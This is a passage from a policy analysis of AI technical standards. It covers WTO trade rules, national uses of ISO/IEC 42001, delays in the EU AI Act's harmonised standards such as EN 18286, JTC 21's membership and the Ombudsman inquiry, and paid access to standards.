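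A more precise AI standard would have more legal force, which could help or harm safety. Suppose ISO published a weak test for biological risk and a country required a much stricter one. Another government could argue that the stricter test was an unnecessary trade barrier and that the ISO test should replace it. The country could reply that the ISO test was ineffective for the level of protection it wanted. The complaining government would then have to prove otherwise, which would be hard while experts disagree about what tests show. Still, people who want strict national laws have some reason to prefer no international standard to a weak one.

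Only governments can bring WTO complaints, so an AI developer has to persuade one to act for it. Enforcement has also become weaker since the sardine case. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can now stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. The EU, China, Japan and others have agreed on a substitute appeals process for disputes among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

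The treaty can still influence national regulations when no dispute reaches a ruling. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use a domestic security standard called WAPI, which was incompatible with the international Wi-Fi standard. The United States objected, partly on WTO grounds, and China suspended the requirement in 2004. Officials drafting an AI rule for goods have a similar reason to check it against ISO's standards before anyone objects.

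### How countries have used the standards

Outside the EU, where the AI Act relies on separate European standards, governments have given ISO and IEC's AI standards quite different legal roles.

| Place | Main law or policy | Role of ISO/IEC AI standards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | Interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023 | Voluntary national edition of ISO/IEC 42001 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Guidance, as the act encourages certification without naming an ISO standard |
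| Japan | AI Promotion Act, in force since 2025 | Guidance, with a voluntary national edition of ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary text | Guidance |
| Texas | Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026 | Possible part of a defence |
| Montana | Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025 | One of several frameworks that some operators must consider |
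| Colorado | 2024 AI Act, repealed in May 2026 before it took effect | Would have supported a defence, now has no role |

China has published the full text of ISO/IEC 42001 as GB/T 45081-2024. The prefix "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, as opposed to a mandatory one, which is marked "GB". Providers of public chatbots that follow this standard must still undergo the government's security assessment, for which China wrote its own technical requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 has no pass mark, but a 2024 version of the Chinese requirements set one. Providers had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. Unacceptable answers included ones that undermined the political system.

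South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI law in December 2024, and Sankaran describes the country as the second in the world to enact such a law. The act asks companies that offer "high-impact" AI, used in areas such as health care and hiring, to try to have it tested or certified beforehand. Public bodies must give priority to certified products when they buy high-impact AI. Korea could therefore give an ISO certificate commercial value through procurement without making certification compulsory. A certificate does not replace the act's separate, binding safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

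Japan and Singapore rely more on advice. Japan's act has no fines, and its government tells companies what it expects through the 2024 AI Guidelines for Business, which Sankaran treats as soft law. Singapore published its governance framework in 2019 and added guidance on generative AI in 2024. Its testing toolkit, AI Verify, comes with a document matching its checks to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can reuse evidence from one for the other. Companies are not legally required to use either.

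American states have come closest to giving companies a legal reward for following a named standard. Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to have a risk management programme if they used AI to help make important decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. Companies could have modelled the programme on ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's risk management framework. The act also included an affirmative defence (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). To use it, a company would broadly have had to prove that it had found and fixed its own violation and otherwise complied with a recognised framework such as these.

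None of these provisions took effect, because Colorado replaced the act before its start date of 30 June 2026, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. The replacement passed by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and LawFuel, a legal news site, lists risk management programmes based on NIST or ISO among the requirements it removed. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore lost its most prominent place in American law. Instead of the defence, companies get 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notifies them, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). The new law should take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it.

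Texas still offers something similar. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk management framework. The law does not name ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard probably qualifies. Montana requires companies that let AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy that takes account of ISO's AI standard, NIST's framework or an equivalent. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards, but lets them choose which standards.

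### Do common standards make rules more alike?

The best-known argument for common AI standards is Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Cihon argued that international standards bodies already had the expertise and procedures to reach agreement, and that markets and laws could then enforce the resulting standards across borders. He cited ISO's information security standards, which had spread to nearly 160 countries. He also warned that the AI standards then being developed might do little for safety in fundamental research, partly because leading AI laboratories were not taking part.

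*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report written for a Montreal research centre with funding from Google's charitable arm, makes a similar case for regulatory interoperability. This means deliberate overlap between countries' rules, such as when several governments write the same standard into law. Faveri and colleagues expect it to help trade, help new companies enter markets, and stop multinationals from seeking out the most lenient regulator. But they also cite datasets of more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 AI-related standards. With so many standards available, two governments can both rely on international standards and still set different requirements. The report also described Colorado's act as the first comprehensive state AI law for the private sector, but Colorado repealed the act about six months later.

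*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) makes a more technical proposal, in which every AI system would carry a machine-readable label with information on bias, energy use and the origin of its training data. Laws would define what is acceptable, and technical standards would specify how companies demonstrate it. The paper models the label on the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that spread after the United States government began to require it from suppliers. That precedent is encouraging because a large customer's requirement was enough to spread the practice without a treaty.

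The proposed label would make less difference to the most dangerous models, because none of its three main categories covers what a model can help someone do. Developers could also choose between different measures of fairness, so two labels might not be comparable even on bias. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that shared metrics "do not harmonize legal thresholds". Similarly, the main objection to the whole approach is that countries can adopt the same words and enforce different things.

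The objection looks strong if a developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate releases a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. In China, the developer would still need to pass the security assessment before offering the model to the public. South Korea would require it to assess and reduce the risks if the model was above the computing threshold. Japan's government could investigate and give advice but could not impose a fine under its AI act. Singapore's framework would be advisory. The Texas law mostly targets AI built or used with harmful intent, so the developer might not need a defense under it. Colorado's old act would not have applied, because it covered decisions such as hiring and lending. The certificate would not determine whether the developer could release the model in any of these places.

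Sankaran's comparison supports the same conclusion. He found weak enforcement, though his evidence came partly from Colorado's act, which never took effect. He also found that ISO's standards did not adequately address privacy risks in China, and he proposed regional annexes to deal with such differences. Annexes might make the standards more useful locally, but each one would also make them less uniform across countries.

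Countries can benefit from common standards even if they set different limits. Governments agree on how to measure a car's speed and still set different speed limits. If they also agreed on how to measure a model's ability to help with a biological attack, a developer could run one set of tests for several regulators, and each government could understand another's results. ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes no such tests, and so far it has mostly aligned vocabulary, record-keeping and audits. That lowers costs for companies that sell in several countries, but governments would need a shared way of testing models to tell whether their safety rules were becoming more alike.

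## The late technical standards for the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives technical standards more legal weight than the American state laws do. In Texas, a company that finds its own violation can cite a recognised framework in its defence. In the EU, regulators must presume from the start that a company following the relevant European standard complies with the part of the law that standard covers. Most of these standards are still drafts, and the lack of finished ones helped persuade the EU to postpone the rules that depend on them.

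### What a harmonised standard gives a firm

The standards are for "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. For these systems, Articles 9 to 15 require risk management, suitable training data, event logs and human oversight, among other things. Article 17 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to run a quality management system.

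The AI Act's articles leave out a lot of detail. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure or test. In EU product safety law, legislators commonly set the goals and standards bodies supply the detail. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the AI Act follows this model, unlike earlier digital laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation.

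The Commission requests a standard from CEN and CENELEC, which write and approve it. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Smith warns in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that practitioners often misunderstand this process, and that a harmonised standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has cited it.

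The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. For example, a regulator might doubt that a company chose suitable training data for its CV-screening software. If the company followed a cited standard on datasets, the regulator has to prove that the software breaks the law anyway. Without a standard, the company has to persuade the regulator that its own method was good enough. This matters more because most providers of Annex III systems may assess themselves, so no outside body will have approved the method beforehand.

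### From the request to the first citation

The Commission adopted its request for standards on 22 May 2023, according to iTeh Standards' *M/593*. The request covered ten subjects and set a deadline of April 2025. The Act was still a proposal then and did not appear in the Official Journal until July 2024.

CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024. In the spring of 2025 they said the work would run into 2026, according to Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the earlier request but nevertheless set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, which the standards bodies also missed.

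The draft quality management standard was further along than the others. A JTC 21 working group agreed unanimously on its text on 14 October 2025, the same week that the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the slower drafts. The draft went out for public enquiry from 30 October to 22 January 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it as EN 18286 on 12 July. The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

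By then the EU had delayed some of the law's duties. Those for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI in Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The first citation came almost 41 months after the request. About 17 months passed before JTC 21 approved the EN 18286 project in October 2024. JTC 21 adopted the standard 21 months later, and the citation followed three months after that.

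### The standards still missing

Nine of the ten subjects still have no cited standard. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, describes everything except EN 18286 as in development. The draft numbers below come mainly from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list of major projects that Luxembourg's standards body published in July. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

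| Subject requested | Article of the Act | Document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286, cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Datasets | 10 | prEN 18284, and prEN 18283 on bias |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18281 on computer vision, and ISO/IEC 23282 on language |
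| Robustness | 15 | No JTC 21 draft on the list |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 |

The plan has also kept changing. In December 2025, prEN 18229-2 was a draft on accuracy and robustness, which JTC 21 expected to send out for public enquiry in February. By July 2026, the Luxembourg list used the same number for a draft on transparency. A general draft on accuracy and robustness may still exist, but its place in the plan is hard to determine from outside.

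A company's quality management system can be presumed to comply with Article 17, but there is no comparable presumption for the risk assessments, datasets and tests that the system is supposed to manage. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend or replace it a second time.

### AI progress during the drafting

GPT-4 was two months old when the Commission made its request. AI models can improve a lot even while a standard is in its last stages. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a reasoning test of interactive puzzles. People could solve all of them, and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head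 Gets Dumb* (2026). Over roughly the same eight months, EN 18286 went from the end of its public enquiry to its citation, and the only new drafting was in response to comments.

The delay matters less for some standards than for others. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, and a procedure for approving design changes does not become obsolete when models improve. Many high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applications, are also much simpler than frontier models. The drafts on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are more likely to become outdated, because a test that was demanding when the experts chose it may be too easy, or may miss the main weakness, by the time the Commission cites it.

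### Why the drafts were late

Much of the delay came from disagreement about what the standards should require. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the working group on risk management was still completing a review of more than 400 "reconsideration requests", in which experts asked it to look again at how it had handled their comments. The group was also still clarifying which organisations the standard would apply to. The same issue reported that the Commission had found enough problems in the cybersecurity draft to prompt a comprehensive rewrite.

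Although JTC 21 had hundreds of participants, a shortage of suitable experts made the disagreements slower to settle. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the people who write their standards, so experts need an employer willing to spare them or a lot of free time. In November 2025 Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a lack of technical expertise. JTC 21's secretariat gave a slightly different explanation in slides published as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025): the subject was new and complex, consensus took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard.

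ANEC (2025), which represents consumers in standardisation and takes part in JTC 21, blamed the delay on inefficient management and "obfuscation about what and how standards have to be drafted", as well as technical difficulty. ANEC was arguing against postponing the Act at the time, so it had a reason to present the delay as avoidable. But the Commission and the secretariat had an equally good reason to prefer explanations that did not involve management. None of the three published evidence showing how much each cause contributed.

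The timing of the Commission's request probably mattered less, because the request that replaced the 2023 version covered the same ten subjects, and the standards' drafters could read the final law from July 2024. The 2023 version reflected a proposal that Parliament and the Council later changed, and the replacement came 11 months after the final Act. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215 on a standardisation request* (2025) shows that a draft of the replacement already existed on 14 January 2025. The year spent writing standards for a law whose wording was still changing was perhaps the larger setback.

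### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

JTC 21 could save time by adopting existing international standards. Most of the 11 documents it had published by June 2025 came from ISO and IEC, according to ETUC. But the Commission would accept an ISO or IEC text as a basis for a harmonised standard only if it was compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and requirements.

ISO's management standards define "risk" as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so losing customers is a risk, whereas the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company following ISO/IEC 42001 must still consider harm to individuals and society, but it chooses its own criteria for weighing that harm.

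Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that in May 2024 the Commission's AI Office indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act. JTC 21 approved its own quality management project five months later. This suggests that the ISO text explains some of the 17 months before the project started, though JTC 21 may also have been waiting for the final Act.

Smith lists the elements of Article 17, and *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) compares the main ones with ISO/IEC 42001. The table extends that comparison to all of Article 17.

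| What Article 17 requires | What ISO/IEC 42001 provides |
| --- | --- |
| A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment and changes to a system | No equivalent |
| Design control, verification and quality control for the AI system | General process requirements, with controls the company selects |
| Tests before, during and after development, at a stated frequency | General process requirements, with tests the company selects |
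| A record of the technical standards applied, and of other methods used where harmonised standards fall short | No link to harmonised standards |
| Procedures for handling data, from collection to retention | Optional controls in Annex A |
| The risk management system described in Article 9 | A risk process based on the company's own criteria |
| Monitoring of the system after sale, under Article 72 | Mainly evaluation of the organisation's performance |
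| Reports of serious incidents to the authorities, under Article 73 | No equivalent |
| Procedures for dealing with authorities and the bodies that assess conformity | No equivalent |
| Record-keeping | Largely covered |
| Management of resources, including security of supply | Resources largely covered |
| Clear responsibilities for managers and staff | Largely covered |

ISO/IEC 42001 is useful for assessing how a company manages AI overall but poor for assessing individual products. An auditor using it can conclude that a hospital supplier manages AI responsibly without establishing that its diagnostic software meets the Act. EN 18286, by contrast, requires evidence for each AI system in its scope. It also defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO's general definition refers instead to the requirements of customers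 and other interested parties.

Companies' freedom to leave out ISO/IEC 42001 controls was another obstacle. Smith explains that a harmonised standard may not leave such decisions to the provider. This makes sense because the presumption of conformity would otherwise let a company drop an inconvenient requirement and still leave the regulator to prove it wrong.

Naderi and colleagues work for BSI, which sells audits and so gains from a second standard. They are still more favourable to ISO/IEC 42001 than one might expect, finding a high overlap between the two standards in planning, staffing, documentation and management responsibility. A company with an ISO certificate would therefore already have some of what the second standard requires.

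European countries have to adopt EN 18286 as a national standard, which makes requirements more alike within Europe, but a developer that uses ISO/IEC 42001 in Japan or Singapore now needs extra evidence for the EU. For this reason, *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, from the German digital industry association Bitkom, calls for reusing existing industry practice wherever possible. For quality management, at least, the table suggests that the EU could not have reused existing practice without either weakening Article 17 or adding most of what EN 18286 now contains.

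### The October 2025 measures

A JTC 21 draft normally follows much the same route as an ISO draft, from agreement in a working group to a public enquiry and then a second vote on the revised text. The Technical Boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive the results "for information and final comments". The Boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft without the second vote if its public enquiry was positive.

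In September, the boards had already freed up some capacity by postponing new AI projects that did not support the Act. The risk management group had also set aside contributions to a catalogue of AI risks so that it could finish its main text sooner. These steps delayed useful work but did not change who had to agree to a standard.

Dropping the second vote changes that. Suppose a country supports a draft on bias but points out during the enquiry that one of its tests misses discrimination against older applicants. The working group would normally have to deal with the comment before the final vote. Under the October measures, CEN and CENELEC could publish the text unchanged and leave the correction to the next version. If the Commission cited the first version, companies could rely on the flawed test in the meantime. A country that wants its comments addressed might therefore do better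 to vote against the draft, which would make a positive enquiry less likely.

The leaders of several of the standards projects soon objected. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported on 23 October that they had written to CEN and CENELEC, arguing that handing the drafts to selected experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the basic principles of standardisation. Their complaint is more serious than one from people who had lost an argument in committee, because they were responsible for finishing the standards.

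Outside the committee, the law firm CMS was mainly concerned about the effect on companies. Its *Speed vs Safety* (2025) told clients to expect late changes to the fast-tracked drafts and revisions soon after publication, so a company that moved early might have to redo part of its work. Others complained that the process was secretive and dominated by large companies. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) took up the issue of secrecy.

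CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers and small businesses. The working groups would still see each draft, and anyone could comment during the enquiry. According to the November issue of ETUC's newsletter, JTC 21's chair also prepared an implementation plan to address the experts' concerns. The Commission later agreed to check every draft before its enquiry, which reduces the risk that CEN and CENELEC will publish a text the Commission then refuses to cite.

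The reply is reasonable about access, but the project leaders' main complaint was about who decides. A working group that receives a text for final comments has less control over it than one that must agree on it. An open enquiry also mostly helps those who can spare someone to read several long technical drafts in twelve weeks. In slides published by CEN and CENELEC (2026), trade union representatives said that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part, and that they did not have 34 experts to lobby the 34 national bodies that vote.

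It is also unclear how much time the measures saved. The boards wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, and by late October the Commission had cited none on the delayed subjects. EN 18286 seems to have taken the ordinary route, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records the close of a formal vote on 11 June. That was 20 weeks after its enquiry ended, including the time spent answering comments, so skipping the vote would have saved less than five months out of almost 41. The small drafting group could have saved more, because most of the delay arose before the enquiry stage, but no finished standard exists yet to judge it by.

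### Whether the law should have waited

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards and national governments' slow preparations as reasons for changing the Act. Both had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected.

The Commission's original plan, from November 2025, was more flexible. The duties would start six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available for Annex III systems, and 12 months after for Annex I products. The latest possible start dates were December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, and these are the dates that now apply. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that SME United, which represents small businesses, supported the link to standards, while the technology association CCIA Europe wanted the two latest dates fixed in advance.

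Small companies have a stronger argument for waiting than large ones. A large provider can pay lawyers and engineers to work out what an appropriate level of accuracy means, while a firm with ten employees may have to guess. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million a year. But it did not carry out a separate impact assessment, and an estimate of compliance costs doesn't include any harm the duties would have prevented during the delay.

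ANEC answered that harmonised standards are voluntary, so the law could have applied without them. Companies could have started with the Act's own text and adjusted when the standards arrived. ANEC also warned that postponement would show that technical delays could hold up regulation. This danger seems real, because if a duty begins only when a standard is ready, anyone who opposes the duty gains by prolonging the drafting, and committees that work by consensus give them plenty of opportunities to do so. Fixed dates reduce that incentive, although companies may reasonably expect a second delay to lead to a second postponement.

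Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver, and following these specifications also gives a presumption of conformity. In April 2025 a spokesperson said that the Commission might offer "alternative solutions" if the standards were late (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*). Common specifications might have been quicker, but the Commission would have needed many of the same scarce experts and could have been accused of bypassing the standards bodies.

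Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticises the postponement, but from the opposite position to ANEC. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU has delayed them without reducing them. The delay will be useful if standards for the nine remaining subjects are cited in the Official Journal well before December 2027. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the start of its public enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a draft that entered its enquiry in January 2027 would be cited only after the duties for Annex III systems had begun.

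### General-purpose models

None of the ten subjects deals with the release of a frontier model as such. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon does not count as high-risk for that reason alone, because the high-risk category depends mainly on what a system is for. EN 18286 would matter to the model's developer if the developer also sold a high-risk system built on the model, such as a hiring tool. The standard would then require evidence that the hiring tool complied with the Act, but that evidence would probably reveal little about the risk from biological weapons.

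The Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for it, and pointed developers to a Code of Practice that cannot give them a presumption of conformity. If the Commission made a request in December 2026 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first citation would come in May 2030. The work might go faster if the request were based on a finished law, but the experts would have to agree on how to test for dangerous capabilities, which is probably harder than agreeing on how to run a quality management system.

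## Who writes AI standards: the complaint to the European Ombudsman

The public cannot look up who writes the standards for the EU AI Act, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership list or meeting minutes of their committee JTC 21. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, criticised this secrecy and argued that technology companies dominated the committee. The group later complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration by EU institutions.

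### What the group asked and what the Commission answered

The group sent its first questions to the Commission on 19 December 2024, while it was finishing the report. It asked whether the secrecy allowed democratic control, and whether Microsoft should have hosted a JTC 21 meeting in its Dublin office. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, said that privacy and copyright prevented a wider release of the documents, but that anyone could ask to join through a national standards body and read them. It added that the host country's standards body chose the venue and that a university had hosted the next meeting. It also said that CEN and CENELEC were private bodies and that the Commission was therefore "not responsible for the content they produce".

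In May 2025 the group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk management. The Commission replied in August that it held no such documents. The officials who monitor JTC 21 can see a list of members on the committee's online platform, but it shows only the national standards body that appointed each expert, not the company the expert works for.

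By then the group had gone to the Ombudsman, on 16 July. It wanted the Commission to introduce rules similar to those for its own expert groups, which would mean:

- publishing the affiliation of each expert;
- making consultants name the clients they represent;
- publishing minutes and working documents;
- improving the balance of interests on the committee.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter containing 13 questions, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She found the Commission's denial of responsibility hard to reconcile with EU case law, which requires the Commission to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail.

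The European Commission gave a fuller answer in February 2026. It now accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But it rejected applying the rules for expert groups to JTC 21, because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That requirement would exclude everyone who works for a company that sells AI.

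This is a good reason not to copy the rule on conflicts of interest, but it does not justify keeping experts' employers secret. CEN and CENELEC could publish an expert's employer and still let her take part. The Commission's only response on publishing employers was that the effect on the two bodies' business model would need assessing.

### What the Ombudsman found and what she cannot compel

By April 2026 the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Anjinho then asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

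European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026, 16 months after the complaint, and found no maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with keeping the standards bodies accountable, reviewing the content of standards before approving them and working to involve civil society. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later under a headline about the request for transparency, so someone who read only the headline could easily think the complaint had succeeded.

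The Ombudsman cannot order the Commission to do anything, and she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC because they are not EU institutions. The Commission may well cooperate anyway. Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026) reports that EU institutions followed 78% of her suggestions. But here the Commission would cooperate by encouraging CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations and can refuse.

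The Commission has some leverage. Its request for the AI standards already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they involve small companies and civil society. The request expires in February 2027, and the Commission could require them to publish affiliations in any new one. CEN and CENELEC could refuse such a request, but they would lose work that gives their standards legal force.

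### Who sits on JTC 21

Because there was no public list, Corporate Europe Observatory searched online, mainly on LinkedIn, for people who said they were involved in JTC 21. It found 143.

| Type of member | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, most of which had only one representative. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the members, and Amazon had two.

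The sample was incomplete, since the Commission knew of more than 200 registered experts at the time. If there were exactly 200, including all 143 in the sample, corporations and consultancies could have made up between 39% and 68% of the committee, depending on who the other 57 were. Consultants also have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work, so an online search may overrepresent them.

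In January 2025 the Commission agreed that most of the experts came from industry. A year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of them. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. The results are on the members' platform, and the Commission's reply did not include the response rate or the number in each category.

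The two counts may be less contradictory than they look. If the consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had described themselves as independent, only 38% of the sample would have represented companies. Which group has the majority may therefore depend on whom the consultants work for, which is a good reason to require them to disclose their clients.

Neither count measures influence. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch and so place employees in several delegations. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about participants from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that drafting often starts with an open call for contributions, so a company that already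 has an internal policy can submit it and frame the discussion. These accounts come from critics of the process, but both mechanisms are plausible, and a head count would miss them. A head count could also exaggerate corporate influence, since some members may rarely attend, companies disagree with one another, and national bodies cast the formal votes.

A better test would compare each participant's proposals with the finished text, but outsiders can't do this without the working documents. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time of the report, said that global companies wanted European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones. They did not get this on quality management, because the Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable and JTC 21 wrote a separate standard. This is slight evidence that the number of corporate participants does not decide every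 outcome when the Commission objects.

### Which countries take part in SC 42

ISO does publish which countries belong to SC 42. More than 100 of ISO's 170 members take no part in the committee's work before the enquiry ballot. The United States, China, India, Japan and the largest EU countries participate, but only five of Africa's 54 countries have participated.

A membership list shows who may vote but not who has the expertise to write a draft. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical safety and evaluation. A government can join a committee fairly quickly, but training people who can argue about how to test a model takes much longer.

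Wider membership also does not help every under-represented group. JTC 21 can adopt SC 42's standards, and Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues warn in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) that SC 42's global membership may further dilute the influence of weaker European stakeholders. A new member from Africa or Latin America would make SC 42 more representative of the world's countries, but it would also give a European consumer group one more delegation to persuade.

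### Paying to read the standards

CEN, CENELEC, ISO and IEC depend on sales of standards to fund their work. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to defend charging for standards that support EU law.

The 2016 judgment arose from a dispute over a youth centre in Dublin. The builder, James Elliott Construction, sued its supplier after rock fill it had bought swelled and damaged the building. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard for such materials. The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private organisation writes it. Anjinho relied on this judgment when she questioned the Commission about its duty to monitor.

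If a standard is part of the law, people have a strong claim to read it without paying. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused and a lower court agreed, but on 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

The two sides read this judgment differently. The applicants' lawyers said it would require "a full reset" of the system because national bodies could hardly go on selling texts that the Commission had to give away, according to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024). CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) pointed out that the Court had not followed its Advocate General's proposal to exclude harmonised standards from copyright. Verfassungsblog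 (2024), a forum for legal scholars, noted that the judgment left open whether the EU must publish the standards in full or only release them on request.

So far the Commission releases the standards on request, through a website that requires an EU account. One applicant did not get a timely reply, appealed in July 2024 and received a link that November (European Commission, 2025). For one of the standards, on environmental labels, the Commission had only the cover and foreword in English.

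EN 18286 should now fall under the 2024 judgment, since the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal in October 2026. The Commission argues that the judgment does not cover drafts and minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Journal. Anjinho observed that the Court had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants, so the question remains open.

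ISO and IEC want to limit free access to their standards. They asked the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision of 27 September 2024 that granted access to international standards they own, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Recours introduit le 6 décembre 2024* (2025). In the journal's *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argue that the Commission failed to consult them, to assess the public interest in international standards separately from harmonised ones, and to consider possible harm to international relations. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Its ruling could affect the AI Act, because the planned standards on logging and on the accuracy of language systems include ISO/IEC documents.

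According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, another judgment requires free access for everyone to ISO standards that EU legislation makes compulsory, and requires the EU legislator to pay for it. If standards bodies instead raised membership fees to replace lost sales income, more people could read the standards but fewer could afford to help write them.

### Should engineers decide questions of rights?

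Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised a more basic objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), three years before the Act became law. They argued that much of the real rule-making would happen in CEN and CENELEC, where experts would have to make value judgements with little democratic oversight.

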